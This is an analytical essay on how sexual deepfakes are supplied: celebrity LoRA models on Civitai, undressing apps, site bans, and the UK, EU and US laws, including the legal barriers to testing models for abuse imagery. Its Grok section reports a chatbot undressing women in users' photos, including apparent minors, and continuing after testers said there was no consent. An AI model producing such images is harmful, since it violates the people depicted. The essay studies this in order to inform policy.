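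The supply chain for sexual deepfakes starts with a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which turns a written description into a picture. The developers of both have published weights, and designers, advertisers and animators use the models lawfully. A general model can't draw a particular private person well, because its training data included few or no pictures of that person.

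An add-on model lets an image generator depict a subject it can't reproduce well on its own. The usual kind, called a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), is a small file of extra weights that steers the general model towards one subject without changing the original. Many add-ons imitate a drawing style or a type of object. Making one that imitates a particular person takes as few as 20 photographs and a powerful home computer. People share the files on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face.

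With undressing apps, also called nudification apps, the customer only has to upload a photograph of a clothed person to get back a fake nude. A general image editor that a company hosts can do much the same if its safeguards allow it.

The share of lawful use shrinks along this chain from general models to apps, so a rule aimed at the apps burdens far fewer people than one aimed at the models. But few companies can build a good general model, while almost anyone can put an app on top of one, so a government that targets apps has many more suppliers to pursue.

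### Counting the models

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the public records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of these models were made to generate realistic likenesses of real people. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

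Some of the subjects were not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Film and television actresses were the most common subjects, with 46 models, and 14 of the models depicted performers in pornography.

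The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the roughly 2,000 that were deepfake models, 96 per cent depicted women and about nine in ten were on Civitai. The supply grew sharply in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December 44 per cent of new Flux add-ons on Civitai imitated a real person.

The study measured how many models were available, not how many sexual images people made. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer carried an explicit one. Civitai forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet, so the tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images. But *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat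 of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*, from the British online safety charity SWGfL, overstates the finding by describing all 35,000 as models for creating sexual content. On the other hand, one download can produce any number of images, and the count leaves out privately shared models.

The uploaders were a fairly small group of 2,804. About half had posted a single model, and one had posted 975. Tips on the site came to only about $1,500, so most uploaders can't have been motivated by them. Banning the busiest accounts would have reduced new uploads, as the researchers suggested, although anyone banned could open another account.

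### The restrictions and their status

| Restriction | Example | Status in early December 2026 | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a general product | X's limits on Grok | Company policy | Other products, and open models on private computers |
| Site ban on models of real people | Civitai, May 2025 | Company policy | The same files on other sites |
| Ban on purpose-built tools | Undressing tools, England and Wales | In force since 29 June 2026 | Merely possessing a tool |
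| Ban on purpose-built tools | Child abuse image generators, UK | Passed by Parliament; not in force in August | General models that nobody has adapted |
| Ban on tools and on unsafe general systems | EU AI Act | In force since 2 December 2026 | Suppliers whom regulators cannot reach |
| Use-based rule | US Take It Down Act | Fully in force since May 2026 | Making an image and keeping it |

### Grok and the limits of a paywall

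At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and Grok published the results as replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued over scraping, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate counted images of people in revealing clothing and did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok had invented.

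On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. This capability-agnostic restriction was poorly targeted, because it stopped free users from making even a cartoon of a cat while subscribers could still generate images that undressed strangers. Payment attaches a name to an account, which may deter some people, but free users could still make images in the separate Grok app.

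Within a week X announced a narrower limit: Grok would refuse to put real people into revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. The surge of these images in replies on X subsided. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and most of their requests still produced sexualised pictures, even after they told it that the person had not agreed. Some of the activity had therefore moved from public replies to private chats. The victim is less exposed there, since strangers do not see the picture under her own post, but nobody outside the company can count the images the chatbot makes.

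X can change both limits at any time, but the new European rules give it a legal reason to keep safeguards for users in Europe.

### Civitai's ban on real people

Before 2025, Civitai's rules banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models for making them, so an uploader could comply by illustrating a model with a modest portrait. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter, since they prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models there and thought that the site's moderation relied mostly on complaints.

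In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai announced that it would remove every model of a real person. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) welcomed the change and noted that it would remove all 35,000 models in the study. The rule also shut out satirists and people who had agreed to be depicted. Hawkins and colleagues had suggested a narrower rule requiring uploaders to show evidence of consent. That would protect more lawful users, but someone would have to check the evidence, and consent forms are easy to forge.

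In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. If these all came from the 35,000, about one in seven reappeared on a single site within two months. Counting files probably understates the displacement, because some models were much more popular than others and users had good reason to save those first. The 100 most downloaded made up 0.3 per cent of the "Celebrity" models but received nearly 10 per cent of the downloads.

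The models were also easy to replace. At the December 2024 rate, uploaders would have needed a little over 14 months to post as many as Civitai deleted. The deletion helped most if it made uploaders stop or casual users give up looking. Nobody appears to have published download totals for the period after the ban, so its effect on the number of images is unknown. Mr. Deepfakes, a large site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed in the same month, and the effect of its closure is also unknown. The closure removed a well-known meeting place, but no public count shows how many users moved elsewhere.

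Civitai did better on material involving children. The researchers found no models there for producing realistic images of minors. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and was removing five to ten models a month. These figures cover only the models it caught, but they suggest that a site can keep a category of model scarce by looking for such models before anyone complains.

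### Banning tools made for the purpose

Britain has two separate offences. Under the first, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been a crime in England and Wales since 29 June to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for making fake intimate images of adults. The maximum sentence is three years. The tool can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence can cover an add-on model as well as a website.

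Courts decide what a tool is for by asking what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances. A seller gains little from a notice saying "for entertainment only" if everything else about the product suggests it is for undressing people in images. A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. Internet companies that only store a user's file are not liable unless they learn what it is and fail to remove it promptly.

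The second offence, in section 72, covers possessing, making or supplying tools made or adapted for creating child abuse images, and carries up to five years in prison. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), which reproduces the House of Lords record, reports the government's reason for the offence, which was that the images were already illegal but the specially trained models behind them were not. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. None of the three sections was in force in August 2026, so prosecutors still had to rely on the older laws about the images themselves.

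These offences resemble tool restrictions but are much narrower than a rule against image generators, because they depend on a test of purpose. They do not cover Stable Diffusion itself, only versions trained for abuse. An offender can still privately train the lawful general model for that purpose. Section 72 would make that a crime too, though to enforce it the police would have to find the file on his computer.

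Police guidance on the undressing offence came out on 15 October, according to the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The offence is only five months old, and there are no published figures yet to show whether fewer people use such apps. The law's obvious weakness is suppliers abroad. It applies to British citizens and companies wherever they act, but a foreign operator with no British assets can ignore it, much as Clearview ignored its fines.

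#### The European version

The EU's ban is broader because it also puts duties on general systems. Its first part forbids systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The second part covers child sexual abuse material. Both parts took effect on 2 December. Regulation 2026/1744 introduced the ban by amending the AI Act, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines.

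A company can break the rule without intending to make an undressing tool. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which described the provisional deal negotiators reached in May. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. The maximum fines are the same as for the Act's ban on scraping faces, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

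Under this wording, a company that hosts a general image editor has to keep it from undressing people, but doesn't have to withdraw it or charge for it. The duty is harder to apply to open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. A regulator could accept the measures a developer took before release, or could decide that measures so easily undone are not reasonable. Regulators have not had time to decide, and their decision matters a lot to companies like the maker of Flux.

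Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, argued that victims could seek a remedy under the earlier law only after discovering an image, and that the ban would stop the abuse "at source". He is right that the earlier law depended on discovery, and a victim may never learn that an image exists. But the ban can stop the abuse at source only where Europe can enforce it against the supplier.

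### Punishing the act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, regulates the publication of images rather than the tools that make them. It criminalizes publishing, or threatening to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a computer-generated image. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a requirement the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

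A rule like this does not restrict lawful use of image models, and it applies equally to a picture made with Photoshop, so an offender cannot avoid it by switching tools. The removal duty does burden lawful speech, though. EFF opposed it because a platform with two days to decide will tend to delete whatever someone complains about, including lawful pictures. The law also depends on the victim finding the image, and it does not punish someone who makes one and keeps it private.

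Britain closed that last gap on 6 February 2026, when it became an offence under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Customers of undressing apps now commit a crime, as do the suppliers. Police will seldom learn of an image that the maker never shares, so the offence may matter most when they search a suspect's phone for another reason.

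No published study seems to compare the number of these images before and after either law. Removal requests would be an unreliable measure, because a law that encourages victims to come forward can increase requests even as the number of images falls.

### How the British ban caught testers

A developer has to test its model to learn whether it can produce child abuse images, and a successful test creates an illegal image. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote as a Home Office minister that companies either could not lawfully test for such material or ran a significant legal risk by doing so. They therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed. The same problem applied to non-consensual images of adults and to extreme pornography.

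The ban on child abuse image generators would have added to the danger, because it covers possession. A charity that downloaded a suspicious add-on to find out what it did would possess a generator if its suspicion was right. A developer that weakened its own model to learn what a criminal could do with it might have "adapted" one. The Act gives a defence to anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and separate defences to the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A tester might succeed with the first defence, but would have to prove it after being charged.

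The bill already let ministers authorise testing for child abuse images. The amendment that Hanson announced on 12 November 2025 replaced that power with a wider one that also covered intimate images of adults, extreme pornography, and text such as advice on grooming children. Sections 111 and 112 of the Act that Parliament passed let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The regulations may provide for conditions, fees, the withdrawal of an authorisation, and fines for breaking the rules.

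The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images from the internet. The Act does not limit ministers to these groups, so they could also authorise a university laboratory. But no one has a right to be authorised, and the Act does not say what an applicant would have to show.

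These sections took effect on 29 June 2026 only as a power to make regulations, and no regulations appear to have followed. Until they do, there is no new defence, and the risk Hanson described remains. The delay does less harm while the ban on generators is not yet in force either. If ministers bring in the ban first, testers will be worse off than before the Act.

The list of offences has another gap: it covers child abuse image generators and the creation of fake intimate images, but omits the new offence of making or supplying an undressing tool. An authorised tester that built such a tool to study it would have to rely on the general defences, such as having taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. Keeping the tool locked in a laboratory should meet that test, though no court has said so. Ministers can add the offence to the list by regulation.

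European laboratories running the same test could have different legal protection depending on their country. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's prohibition on child abuse material allows a defence for people who do not act "without right", and national law defines that term.

#### What independent researchers still cannot do

A researcher in Britain cannot safely check whether an image model's protections against child abuse material work without authorisation. Researchers can lawfully test protections for images of adults by using volunteers' own photographs with their consent, but there is no equivalent for children. They can still count models and read the sites' rules, as Hawkins and colleagues did, or have a training set checked against official lists of known abuse images, as the Stanford Internet Observatory did with LAION-5B. Neither method shows what a finished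 model will produce.

The case for requiring researchers to get permission is stronger for image generators than for hacking tools. Researchers can demonstrate a software exploit harmlessly by making it open the Windows Calculator, but a successful test of an image generator produces abusive material, and offenders could claim to be doing research. Government vetting is also better than letting the company whose model is being tested decide who gets access, as happens with most hosted AI models.

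The government's choice of testers still matters. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result, and a charity may depend on the developer's cooperation. Sections 111 and 112 do not require testers to publish their findings, so unless ministers add that condition, the public may have to rely on a company's own claim that its model passed.
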